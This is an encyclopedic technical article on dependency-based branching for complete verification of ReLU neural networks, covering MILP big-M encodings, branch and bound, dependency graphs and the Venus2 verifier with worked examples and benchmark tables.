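# Dependency-based branching for complete verification of ReLU neural networks (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021)

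## What a complete verifier must decide, and why it is slow

Dependency-based branching speeds up programs that prove or refute statements about a neural network's outputs. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London introduced it in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, a paper for the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common choice in image recognition. Each unit, or neuron, adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get its pre-activation, z. The neuron is active and outputs z if z is at least zero; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

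A proof about the whole network must cover every combination of active and inactive neurons that can arise, of which there may be many. The method divides the proof into cases by splitting on the neuron whose state fixes the states of the most other neurons, so that each case has fewer combinations to check.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio were concerned with safety-critical systems, whose developers have to show before deployment that error rates are small. Doubts about the fragility and opacity of neural networks make this hard. Testing cannot remove those doubts, because it can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none, a point that Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, take from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A proof could serve as evidence in certification, and a counterexample could help to improve the network.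 In 2021, however, the methods that always reach a definite answer worked on small networks and could not analyse those used for vision. Scale is still a difficulty. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem; the networks in that competition range from 100 parameters to 138 million.

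### The verification problem

Given a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a complete verifier must decide whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Kouvaros and Lomuscio take X to be a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input coordinate, and Y to be the set of outputs that satisfy one linear inequality.

A widely used example is an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified in *Reluplex*. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, which take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder and recommend a manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. For this property, X is the set of situations with a distant intruder, and Y is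 the set of outputs that give this advice.

Image classifiers need another kind of property because, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. We can, however, require that small changes to a picture not alter its label. Local robustness is this requirement for a single image. For an image with label c and a perturbation radius ε, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. The network is robust if the score for c stays above the score for every other label throughout X. Since Y is a single inequality, each other label needs a separate verification problem. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten labels, so one image and one radius give nine problems, and all nine must have a positive answer. The guarantee then covers only that image and that radius.

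Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it. An incomplete verifier checks an enlarged set of outputs that is easy to compute and certain to contain all the real ones. If this set fits inside Y, the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier can't settle the question, because the part outside Y may contain no real output.

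The loss can be large. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the exact size of the smallest pixel change that misleads some small digit classifiers, and compared it with what incomplete methods could guarantee. The best guarantee was less than half the true value, so a network robust up to a radius of 0.1 would have been certified only up to a radius below 0.05. Tjeng and colleagues also explain that a complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every question only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit it leaves some questions open too, and more time or a faster method settles more of them.

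### Bounds on the neurons

Before a verifier can analyse neuron states, it needs bounds on each pre-activation over the inputs in X. Bound propagation computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every pre-activation, layer by layer from the input. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which uses only the end points of the ranges. It takes little compute, and the true range always lies inside the computed one. But it treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently, so the computed range is often far too wide.

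Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate the effect with the expression 2x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range of x, [0, 1], from the range of 2x, [0, 2], and gets [−1, 2]. Symbolic bounds keep the expression itself, so 2x − x simplifies to x before any numbers are substituted, and the result is exact.

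This difference can determine whether a property is proved. In another of their examples, a network takes as input an intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, the output is the first minus the second, and the property requires an output below 20. Interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. Symbolic subtraction gives x + 2y, whose range of [6, 16] proves it.

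Both neurons in this example are active for all allowed inputs, so the symbolic bounds stay exact. A neuron is stable if its bounds l and u fix its state: with l ≥ 0 it is always active, and with u ≤ 0 its output is always 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and symbolic methods have to approximate its output because no single linear expression describes it. Loose bounds can cause a neuron to be classified as unstable even though its state is the same for every input in X.

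### Encoding an unstable neuron

A stable neuron is a linear function of its inputs, but an unstable one has a kink at zero that linear constraints alone cannot reproduce. Kouvaros and Lomuscio follow earlier work in handling the kink with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must take whole-number values. The inequality that defines Y can be written to require that a linear expression in the outputs be greater than zero. The MILP minimises that expression over the inputs in X, and the property holds exactly when the minimum is above zero.

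Each unstable neuron brings in a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, together with four constraints known as the big-M encoding. The letter x now stands for the output of the neuron:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u·δ
- x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes x ≤ 0. Together with the first, this forces x = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes x ≤ z. Together with the second, this forces x = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the neuron exactly as long as δ is an integer.

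The constraints are no longer exact when δ may be a fraction. For example, if l = −1 and u = 2, the last two constraints are x ≤ 2δ and x ≤ z + 1 − δ. At z = 0, both δ = 0 and δ = 1 give the correct output, x = 0, but δ = 1/3 allows x to be as large as 2/3. In general, the relaxed constraints allow x to reach the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. The line and the graph enclose a triangle, which Tjeng and colleagues note is the convex hull of the graph, so no linear constraints on z and x alone can fit a single neuron more closely.

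The size of the triangle depends on the bounds. If l were −10 and u were 20, the error at z = 0 would be 6⅔ instead of 2/3. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of looser bounds by replacing l and u with one symmetric constant, as several earlier verifiers had done. On one digit classifier, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600, most of it spent computing the bounds.

### Branch and bound

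The relaxed problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Relaxation only adds possibilities, so if the relaxed minimum is above zero, the property holds. If it is zero or less, the cause may be a real counterexample or an impossible value such as the 2/3 above. To find out which, branch and bound splits the problem on a binary variable, with δ = 0 in one sub-problem and δ = 1 in the other. It discards any sub-problem whose relaxed minimum is above zero, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and splits the rest again.

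A network with one input and two neurons shows this. The input z ranges from −1 to 2, both neurons receive z as their pre-activation, and the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 1/2. The two neurons always agree, so the true output is always 1/2 and the property "the output is above zero" holds. The relaxed program cannot prove this, because at z = 0 it allows the first neuron to be 0 and the second to be 2/3, which gives an output of −1/6. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. If it is inactive, z is at most zero, so the second neuron's recomputed bounds are −1 and 0, which make it stable, and the output is exactly 1/2. If the first neuron is active, z is at least zero, so the second is always active too and the output is again 1/2. One split is therefore enough to prove the property, but the bounds must be recomputed after it, because with the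 old ones the inactive case would still allow an output of −1/6.

In the worst case, the search has to fix the state of every unstable neuron, and n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call the set of all 0/1 assignments to the binary variables the ReLU space. For a collision-avoidance network with all 300 neurons unstable, it would contain about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments. Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth also occurs in practice when a solver simply enumerates the cases, which limits that approach to very small networks. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, attribute the performance of branch and bound to the number of unstable neurons and the tightness of the bounds.

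A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for thousands of other problems, and none is known for any of them. Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The result concerns whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in X that leads outside Y. The "for every x" question is the complement of this one and belongs to the class coNP, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) explain in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. The distinction doesn't affect running time, because a procedure that decides one question also decides the other.

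The problem remains hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is hard with just one layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four neurons wide. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, small random changes to all the weights do not make the worst cases easy either. He adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. This leaves room for heuristics, which need to do well only on the networks people build.

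In their repaired proof, Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to the ReLU neurons. They observe that only a linear program remains once every ReLU neuron has a fixed state, and that capping the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. A stable neuron already has a fixed state, so the MILP can use x = z if it is always active and x = 0 if it is always inactive, with no binary variable. Only unstable neurons therefore enlarge the ReLU space.

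Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues support this. They verified two digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLU neurons each, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds; the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network, with 48,064 neurons but only 312 unstable ones, took 46 seconds, so the total number of neurons was a poor guide to the time. The two faster networks were also quicker partly because the bounds ruled out more rival labels in them.

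Kouvaros and Lomuscio build on this fact. A split always makes one neuron stable. If other neurons depend on that neuron, as the second neuron did in the small network above, the split also makes them stable and removes their binary variables from the sub-problem.

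## How dependencies are found and used to choose the split

A dependency is an implication between the states of two unstable neurons that holds for every input in X, such as "whenever p is inactive, q is active". Botoeva and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for a verifier called Venus. Each dependency rules out one of the four joint states of its two neurons, so with n unstable neurons it removes a quarter of the 2ⁿ patterns in the ReLU space.

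Venus passed the dependencies to the MILP solver as extra constraints and let the solver choose where to split. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead use the dependencies to choose the split. They still find dependencies with the tests Venus used in 2020.

### Two tests for a dependency

No program can check an implication by trying every input in X, so Venus works from bounds. Suppose p and q are in the same layer. Venus computes the range that p's pre-activation can take while q's is exactly zero, and then the range of q's while p's is zero. If neither range contains zero, the two signs determine a dependency:

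| p while q is zero | q while p is zero | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| always negative | always negative | if p is active, q is inactive |
| always positive | always positive | if p is inactive, q is active |
| always negative | always positive | if p is active, q is active |
| always positive | always negative | if p is inactive, q is inactive |

Plotting p's pre-activation on the horizontal axis and q's on the vertical axis shows why two checks are enough. Each quadrant is one joint state. Both pre-activations are weighted sums of the same outputs from the previous layer, so if those outputs range over a box, the points fill a convex region. In the first row of the table, this region crosses each axis only on its negative half, so it can't contain a point where both values are positive. If it did, the straight line from that point to where the region crosses the vertical axis would stay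 inside the region and cross the horizontal axis on its positive half.

Neurons in consecutive layers need a different test. Let p feed into q with weight W, let u be the largest output p can produce, and let l̂ and û be the bounds on q's pre-activation. An inactive p outputs 0, so its contribution to q disappears:

- If û − W·u ≤ 0, then q is inactive whenever p is inactive.
- If l̂ − W·u ≥ 0, then q is active whenever p is inactive.

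The first condition can only hold for a positive weight, because interval arithmetic then includes W·u in the upper bound, and subtracting W·u gives the upper bound for when p is inactive. With a negative weight, W·u is part of the lower bound instead. If p is active, nothing follows about q, because p's output can still be anything from 0 to u and q's range is unchanged. The subtraction is safe only for bounds from interval arithmetic. A tighter symbolic bound may include less than the full W·u, and the verifier then has to recompute the bound with p's output set to zero.

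Botoeva and colleagues do not test neurons more than one layer apart. They state a lemma that the dependencies between consecutive layers imply all the longer ones. This is true of dependencies that pass through a neuron with a fixed state in each layer between, but some do not. Suppose p's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 10, a neuron m in the next layer receives p's output plus a value between 0 and 0.1, minus 0.05, and a neuron q in the layer after that receives m's output minus 0.5. If p is inactive, m's pre-activation lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so m may be in either state. But q's pre-activation is at most −0.45, so q must be inactive, even though no chain of consecutive dependencies leads from p to q.

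Missing a dependency like this slows verification but can't cause a wrong answer. The neuron q keeps its binary variable, so the solver has to rule out some activation patterns that no input produces. A false dependency could cause a wrong answer, because it would remove real inputs from the search, and a counterexample might be among them. The tests don't produce false dependencies because they use bounds that always contain the true range, though they can miss real ones when the bounds are loose.

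### A worked example

The following network, made for illustration, has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The neurons A, B and E form the first layer, and C and D form the second. Their pre-activations and interval bounds are:

- A = x₁ + x₂, from −1 to 2
- B = −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, from −2.5 to 0.5
- E = 0.6 − x₁, from −0.4 to 0.6
- C = ReLU(A) − 3·ReLU(B) + 0.1, from −1.4 to 2.1
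- D = ReLU(B) − 0.2, from −0.2 to 0.3

All five neurons are unstable, so the ReLU space has 2⁵ = 32 patterns.

For the first pair, A and B, setting A to zero gives x₂ = −x₁, so B = −2x₁ − 0.5, which is at most −0.5. Setting B to zero gives x₂ = x₁ + 0.5, so A = 2x₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. This is the third row of the table with B as p and A as q, so if B is active, A is active.

The same holds for B and E. When B is zero, x₁ is at most 0.5, because a larger x₁ would require x₂ to exceed 1. E is therefore at least 0.1. When E is zero, x₁ is 0.6 and B is at most −0.1. An active B therefore forces E to be active. A and E don't depend on each other, because E can be anything from −0.4 to 0.6 when A is zero.

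B's largest output is 0.5. B's weight into C is −3, so making B inactive raises C's lower bound from −1.4 to −1.4 + 1.5 = 0.1, and C must be active. B's weight into D is 1, so making B inactive lowers D's upper bound from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and D must be inactive. A narrowly fails the same test for a direct effect on C, because C's upper bound is still 0.1 without A's contribution of up to 2.

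### From the dependency graph to the split

Kouvaros and Lomuscio collect all the dependencies in a directed graph. Every unstable neuron has two vertices, one for each state, and an arrow leads from one vertex to another if the first state forces the second. Each dependency also implies its contrapositive. For example, if neuron B being active forces neuron A to be active, then A being inactive forces B to be inactive.

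The active dependency tree of a neuron contains every vertex that a depth-first search can reach from the neuron's active vertex. The inactive tree is built the same way from the inactive vertex. The trees include effects that pass through several neurons. For example, an inactive A forces B to be inactive, which forces C to be active and D to be inactive. The dependency degree of a neuron is the combined size of its two trees. The formal definition also counts the two starting vertices, but the table omits them because they add 2 to every degree and don't change the ranking.

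| Neuron | Fixed if it is active | Fixed if it is inactive | Degree | Patterns left after a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B, C, D | 3 | 16 + 2 |
| B | A, E | C, D | 4 | 4 + 4 |
| C | none | A, B, E | 3 | 16 + 2 |
| D | A, B, E | none | 3 | 2 + 16 |
| E | none | B, C, D | 3 | 16 + 2 |

B has the highest degree, so the procedure splits on B. In the first sub-problem, B, A and E are active, and only C and D keep their binary variables. In the second, B and D are inactive and C is active, so only A and E keep theirs. Each sub-problem has four possible patterns, which reduces the total from 32 to eight. Only seven of the 32 occur for any input in X, so the split removes all but one of the impossible patterns.

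The MILP encoding of each sub-problem treats every neuron fixed by the split like any other stable neuron. In the sub-problem where the split neuron is inactive, the encoding also adds the constraint z ≤ 0 on its pre-activation, because otherwise the solver could return an input that makes the pre-activation positive while setting the output to zero. The neurons that depend on the split neuron don't need this constraint, because the dependency already guarantees the sign of their pre-activations.

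The procedure then treats each sub-problem as a new verification problem with its own graph. A split can reveal further dependencies. Once B and A are active, for example, C and D are both linear in the inputs: C = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.6 and D = −x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. C is at least 0.2 when D is zero, and D is at least 0.1 when C is zero, so the two can never be inactive together. A split on C now removes this last impossible pattern, leaving three patterns instead of four.

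Splitting stops at a depth set by the user, and the sub-problems then go to the MILP solver. A depth of 4 gives up to 16 sub-problems, which the solver can work on in parallel. Splitting until every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive would leave only linear programs, but there could be far too many of them. Read literally, the published pseudocode makes one more round of splits than the stated depth, because it counts from 0 and stops only after the counter has passed the limit.

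Sometimes a tree contains both states of the same neuron. No input can put a neuron in both states, so the split neuron can never be in the state at the tree's root, and the procedure discards that case without solving it.

This rule can give contradictory results when a pre-activation is exactly zero. Without the constant 0.1, the bounds of C in the example would be −1.5 and 2. The test for an inactive A would give 2 − 2 = 0, so C would have to be inactive, and the test for an inactive B would give −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so C would have to be active. An inactive A also forces B to be inactive, so A's inactive tree would contain both states of C. But many inputs make A inactive, and C is exactly zero for all of them, so discarding the case would lose these inputs. Requiring û − W·u to be strictly below zero in the test for an inactive neuron removes the conflict.

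### Why the answer is correct, and what the splitting costs

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove by induction on the branching depth that their procedure returns "yes" if and only if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Without any splits, the MILP encodes the problem exactly. A split puts every input into at least one of two sub-problems, because the chosen neuron is either active or inactive. Fixing the dependent neurons loses no inputs, since a dependency holds for all of X. Any counterexample to the original property therefore remains in one of the sub-problems. Conversely, the sub-problems contain only inputs from X and describe the fixed neurons exactly, so a counterexample in one of them is also a counterexample to the original property. The same reasoning applies to every further split.

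The choice of neuron plays no part in this proof. A poor choice produces harder sub-problems, and the answer stays the same.

To state the cost, let L be the number of layers, S the number of neurons in the widest layer and bd the branching depth. The graph has at most on the order of L·S² arrows, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow S² steps to identify each one, which gives L·S⁴. Finding the trees takes one search through the graph for each of up to L·S neurons in each state, or L²·S³ steps. The sum of the two is L·S³·(L + S). Since the number of splits roughly doubles with each level, the total is

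O(2^bd · L · S³ · (L + S)).

The analysis time depends most on the network's width. The expression L·S³·(L + S) comes to 42 million for a collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons, and about 26 billion, more than 600 times as much, for a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. These are worst-case figures without constants, and the graph contains only the unstable neurons. Botoeva and colleagues had given the complexity of a complete dependency analysis as only L·S². Even so, the analysis is worthwhile only if it saves the solver more time than it takes. Venus2, the tool that implements the method, limits this overhead by using one graph for several splits and by leaving easy problems to the solver.

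### What other splitting rules aim for

Verifiers had split on neuron states before 2021, but they chose the neuron whose split was likely to tighten the bounds on the network's output, since a tight enough bound proves the property. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes Neurify, a verifier that starts with the unstable neurons that have the largest output gradient, meaning those whose pre-activation has the most influence on the output. Bunel and colleagues estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound on the output, and choose the neuron with the largest estimate. They can score all the neurons in a single backward pass through the network, so their rule takes far less computation than building a dependency graph.

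The degree does not measure a neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron can rank first by fixing the states of many others that have almost no influence on the property. Kouvaros and Lomuscio accept this because they pass the sub-problems to an MILP solver, whose search grows with the number of binary variables. A verifier that relies on repeated relaxation gains more from a split that tightens the bounds, even if every other neuron stays unstable.

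*DEEPSPLIT*, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, comes from the same college and the same 2021 conference and lies between the two approaches. It also considers how a split affects later neurons, but it includes partial improvements. A split that narrows a later neuron's range makes that neuron's relaxation more accurate, even if the neuron remains unstable. Henriksen and Lomuscio score a split by estimating the share of each later neuron's relaxation error that it would remove, weighted by the neuron's effect on the output. The dependency degree does not count a neuron that a split brings very close to being stable but leaves unstable.

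Choosing a neuron by degree is also greedy because it optimizes only the next split. A neuron with a lower degree might have led to better splits later.

A more specific weakness is that the degree adds the counts from the two trees, so it doesn't reflect how evenly the fixed neurons are divided between the two cases. Suppose that 20 other neurons are unstable. One candidate fixes ten of them when it is active and none when it is inactive, so its degree is 10 and a split leaves 2¹⁰ + 2²⁰ patterns, or about 1.05 million. Another candidate fixes four in each case, so its degree is 8 and a split leaves 2¹⁶ + 2¹⁶ patterns, or about 131,000. The rule chooses the first candidate, although the second would leave about an eighth as many patterns. In the worked example, B happened to have both the highest degree and the most even split.

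The same issue arises in integer programming generally. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, analyse a simplified search in which every split improves the bound by a fixed amount in each of its two cases, and the search ends once the total improvement in every branch is large enough. They compare splits whose two gains total 16. The search tree doubles in size for roughly every eight units of required improvement when the gains are 6 and 10, but for every five units when they are 1 and 15.

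Solvers in neighbouring fields therefore tend to avoid a plain sum. Le Bodic and Nemhauser cite a 14% improvement in computing time when an MILP solver switched from a weighted sum of the two gains to their product, but they also show that the product sometimes picks the wrong variable. Some satisfiability solvers also use a product, and Mijnders, de Wilde and Heule (2014), in *Symbiosis of Search and Heuristics for Random 3-SAT*, mention the sum only as a way to break ties.

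*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) proposes filtered smart branching, which uses a fast-to-compute score to pick up to two promising neurons per layer. It then computes quick output bounds for both cases of each candidate and chooses the neuron whose worse case has the best bound. Dependency-based branching could take the balance between the two cases into account with almost no extra computation, since it already finds the size of both trees before adding them.

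## How Venus2 combines branching, bound propagation and the MILP solver

Venus2 is a Python program built on the 2020 verifier Venus, and both use Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, for the optimisation. Venus keeps every binary variable in the MILP and adds the dependencies as constraints, whereas Venus2 uses the dependencies to split the problem before calling Gurobi.

### Dependency cuts in Venus

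Gurobi can run a user's own functions, known as callbacks, at many points during its search. Venus uses a callback to look up which binary variables Gurobi has fixed on the current branch. It then recomputes the bounds of the remaining neurons under those decisions and runs the dependency tests on the new bounds. Botoeva and colleagues do this during the search because most neurons are unstable at the start, and one neuron alone rarely forces the state of another.

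A dependency that Venus finds this way may hold only under the decisions already made, so the constraint has to include them. For the dependency "if p is in state s, then q is in state t", Venus adds the following constraint, called a dependency cut:

v(q, t) ≤ Σ₀ δ + Σ₁ (1 − δ) + v(p, s)

Σ₀ sums over the binary variables that Gurobi has set to 0 on the current branch, and Σ₁ sums over those it has set to 1. The term v(p, s) is 0 if p is in state s and 1 otherwise, so it equals 1 − δ when s is the active state and δ when s is the inactive state.

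If all the decisions still hold and p is in state s, the right-hand side is 0 and q must be in state t. If any decision is different, or p is in its other state, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the cut excludes nothing, so Gurobi can safely keep it for the rest of the search.

In the worked example of the previous section, C and D cannot both be inactive once A and B are active. On that branch, Venus could add the cut 1 − δ_D ≤ (1 − δ_A) + (1 − δ_B) + δ_C. With A and B active and C inactive, this becomes 1 − δ_D ≤ 0, so D must be active. On any branch where B is inactive, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the cut has no effect.

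Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect of the cuts on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. They checked 100 images at a perturbation radius of 0.05, with a limit of one hour per image. The mean times below cover the 97 images that every configuration solved.

| Configuration | Images solved | Mean time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding alone | 98 | 38.15 | 13,555 |
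| With dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.03 | 10,427 |
| With dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.06 | 8,561 |
| With both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.81 | 9,729 |
| With ideal cuts only | 100 | 36.02 | 6,778 |
| All techniques | 100 | 26.52 | 5,953 |

The two kinds of dependency together reduced the mean time by about a third. They helped less with the hardest images, two of which still reached the time limit and took about 7,200 of the 9,729 seconds in total. Ideal cuts are different constraints that tighten a neuron's relaxation by using its individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. They hardly changed the mean time, but with them the verifier solved all 100 images. Venus combines dependencies with ideal cuts, and this full configuration had the lowest total time.

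For the collision-avoidance networks, Botoeva and colleagues switched off the dependency analysis and relied on splitting the inputs. Venus halves the range of one input at a time, choosing the input whose split gives the highest average share of stable neurons. This works well for networks with only five inputs, but a digit image has 784, and input splitting alone raised the mean time for the digit classifier to 42.58 seconds.

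Each run of the analysis takes time, and every cut makes Gurobi's linear programs larger. On the same 100 images, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis in roughly one out of every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks. In *Partition formulations for ReLU NN*, Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) cite this low frequency to argue for alternatives to generating cuts during the search. Kronqvist also helped develop Venus.

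### One query in Venus2

For example, Venus2 might check one digit image against one rival label for a classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. Kouvaros and Lomuscio verified this network with a branching depth of 7 and a threshold of 500 search nodes.

Venus2 first propagates bounds from the image through all six layers and builds a MILP from them. Gurobi then tries to solve the whole problem. If Gurobi finds an answer within 500 search nodes, Venus2 returns it without dependency-based branching. Otherwise, Venus2 goes back to the root of the search and starts to branch. Seven levels of splits give 128 sub-problems, or fewer if some cases are impossible.

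Several processor cores can solve the sub-problems in parallel. Venus already handled its input splits this way, with some processes adding sub-problems to a queue and others solving them. The answer is "yes" only if every sub-problem has a minimum above zero, so the procedure stops and answers "no" as soon as it finds one that does not.

The bounds also determine how many dependencies Venus2 can find. Suppose that p feeds into q with weight 1, p's largest output is 1, and q's upper bound is 1.2. If p is inactive, q's upper bound drops to 0.2, so q can still be active and the test finds no dependency. If tighter bounds on q's other inputs lower its original upper bound to 0.9, an inactive p reduces that bound to −0.1 and forces q to be inactive. A split can have the same effect, because fixing the state of one neuron narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers.

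### How a sub-problem encodes each neuron

A sub-problem at depth 7 carries seven dependency trees, one for each split that led to it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the trees and the bounds to decide which constraints each neuron gets:

| Neuron in the sub-problem | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Active, because of its bounds or because its active state is in one of the trees | x = z |
| Inactive, because of its bounds or because its inactive state is in one of the trees below the root | x = 0 |
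| Inactive, because Venus2 split on it (its inactive state is the root of a tree) | x = 0 and z ≤ 0 |
| Still unstable | big-M constraints with a binary variable δ |

In the worked example, suppose that the case with B inactive only set B's output to 0, without the constraint z ≤ 0. Gurobi could then choose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where B's pre-activation is 0.5. B is active for this input in the real network and C outputs 0, but C would output 1.1 in the MILP.

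Such a constraint would exclude nothing for C and D, which depend on B, because when B's output is 0, C's pre-activation is at least 0.1 and D's is −0.2 for every input.

An active split neuron needs the matching condition z ≥ 0. The constraint x = z alone would allow Gurobi to use an input that makes both z and the output x equal to −1, which no ReLU can produce. The published rule for active neurons gives only x = z, so the condition has to come from elsewhere in the program, such as a general constraint that no neuron's output is negative.

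Leaving out either condition only adds candidates to the search, so it would not exclude any real counterexample. But it could produce a false counterexample and change a correct "yes" to a "no".

### When to branch, and when to build a new graph

If Venus2 built a new dependency graph for every split, it would need 127 graphs for a full tree of depth 7. Kouvaros and Lomuscio reduce this number with what they call iterative branching, in which Venus2 uses the same graph for several splits. Once none of the remaining neurons has any dependencies in the graph, Venus2 recomputes the bounds given the neurons it has fixed and uses the new bounds to build a new graph.

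An old graph remains correct after a split, since a dependency that holds for every input in X holds for every input in a part of X. But it lacks the dependencies the split creates, so the neuron with the highest degree in the old graph may not have the highest degree in an up-to-date one. Iterative branching therefore makes some worse splits but spends less time on graphs.

In the worked example, the first graph has no dependencies left to use after one split. When B is active, only C and D remain, and the first graph has no arrow between them. Their dependency appears only in the new graph, which Venus2 builds from the recomputed bounds.

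Venus2 runs a check called the branch monitor before any branching. Gurobi can solve many queries quickly on its own, and for these, building the graphs and solving the extra MILPs would take more time than it saves. The monitor therefore starts branching only after Gurobi has explored a set number of search nodes without finding an answer.

The right threshold depends on how long Gurobi takes per search node, a common indicator of how hard a MILP is. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used a threshold of 10,000 for a two-layer digit classifier, 5,000 for a four-layer one, and 500 for both the six-layer classifier and the collision-avoidance networks. If the threshold is too low, Venus2 branches on problems that Gurobi was about to solve. If it is too high, Gurobi works on a hard problem for a long time before branching starts, and much of that work may be lost because branching begins again at the root.

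The user sets the threshold and the branching depth before the run. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose them separately for each group of networks, with a depth of 4 for the two smaller digit classifiers and 7 for the rest. A user with a different kind of network would probably have to find suitable values by trial and error.

### Bound propagation in the competition version

Kouvaros and Lomuscio entered Venus2 in the 2021 verification competition. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a version that used both dependency-based branching and the callback cuts from 2020. The two can work together because a sub-problem usually still has unstable neurons after the last split, and cuts can shorten Gurobi's search through their states.

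This version also computed its bounds by optimising each neuron's linear relaxation to reduce the error in later layers. Bak and colleagues do not name the method, but their description fits the one that Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio implemented on top of Venus (*OSIP*, 2021).

Symbolic bound propagation encloses the graph of an unstable neuron between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is λz, where z is the neuron's input, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A common rule is to choose, for each neuron separately, the slope that minimises the area between the lines. For an input between l and u, this gives λ = 1 if u is larger than −l and λ = 0 otherwise.

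The smallest area does not always give the best bounds in later layers, because the best slope depends on how the next layer uses the neuron's output. Suppose that a neuron has pre-activation y, between −1 and 2, and output x. The rule gives λ = 1, so the lower line is y. If a neuron in the next layer receives only x, its lower bound is then −1, whereas λ = 0 would have given the exact value, 0. If it instead receives x − y, with another neuron passing y on, λ = 1 gives the exact lower bound of 0 and λ = 0 gives only −2.

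OSIP therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together. It looks for the slopes that maximize the sum of the next layer's lower bounds, then repeats the calculation for the upper bounds with a separate set of slopes. To save time, it considers only the neurons in the next layer with the loosest bounds. In fully connected networks, Hashemi and colleagues used four such neurons.

Their published formula does not fully match this aim. It bounds each pre-activation in the layer separately, so it would miss the link between x and y in the example above. Wherever an unstable neuron's slope affects the result, the best slope under the formula is zero. Yet the bounds that Hashemi and colleagues measured for OSIP are mostly tighter than those with every slope set to zero, which suggests that the implementation uses more information than the formula does.

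They compared OSIP with the smallest-area rule on the same digit classifiers that Kouvaros and Lomuscio used for Venus2. The table gives the average width of the output bounds at a radius of 0.02, and the average time in seconds:

| Classifier | Width, OSIP | Width, smallest area | Time, OSIP | Time, smallest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.21 | 0.29 | 12.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 layers | 0.32 | 0.99 | 10.4 | 0.10 |
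| 6 layers | 159.71 | 161.21 | 14.89 | 0.15 |

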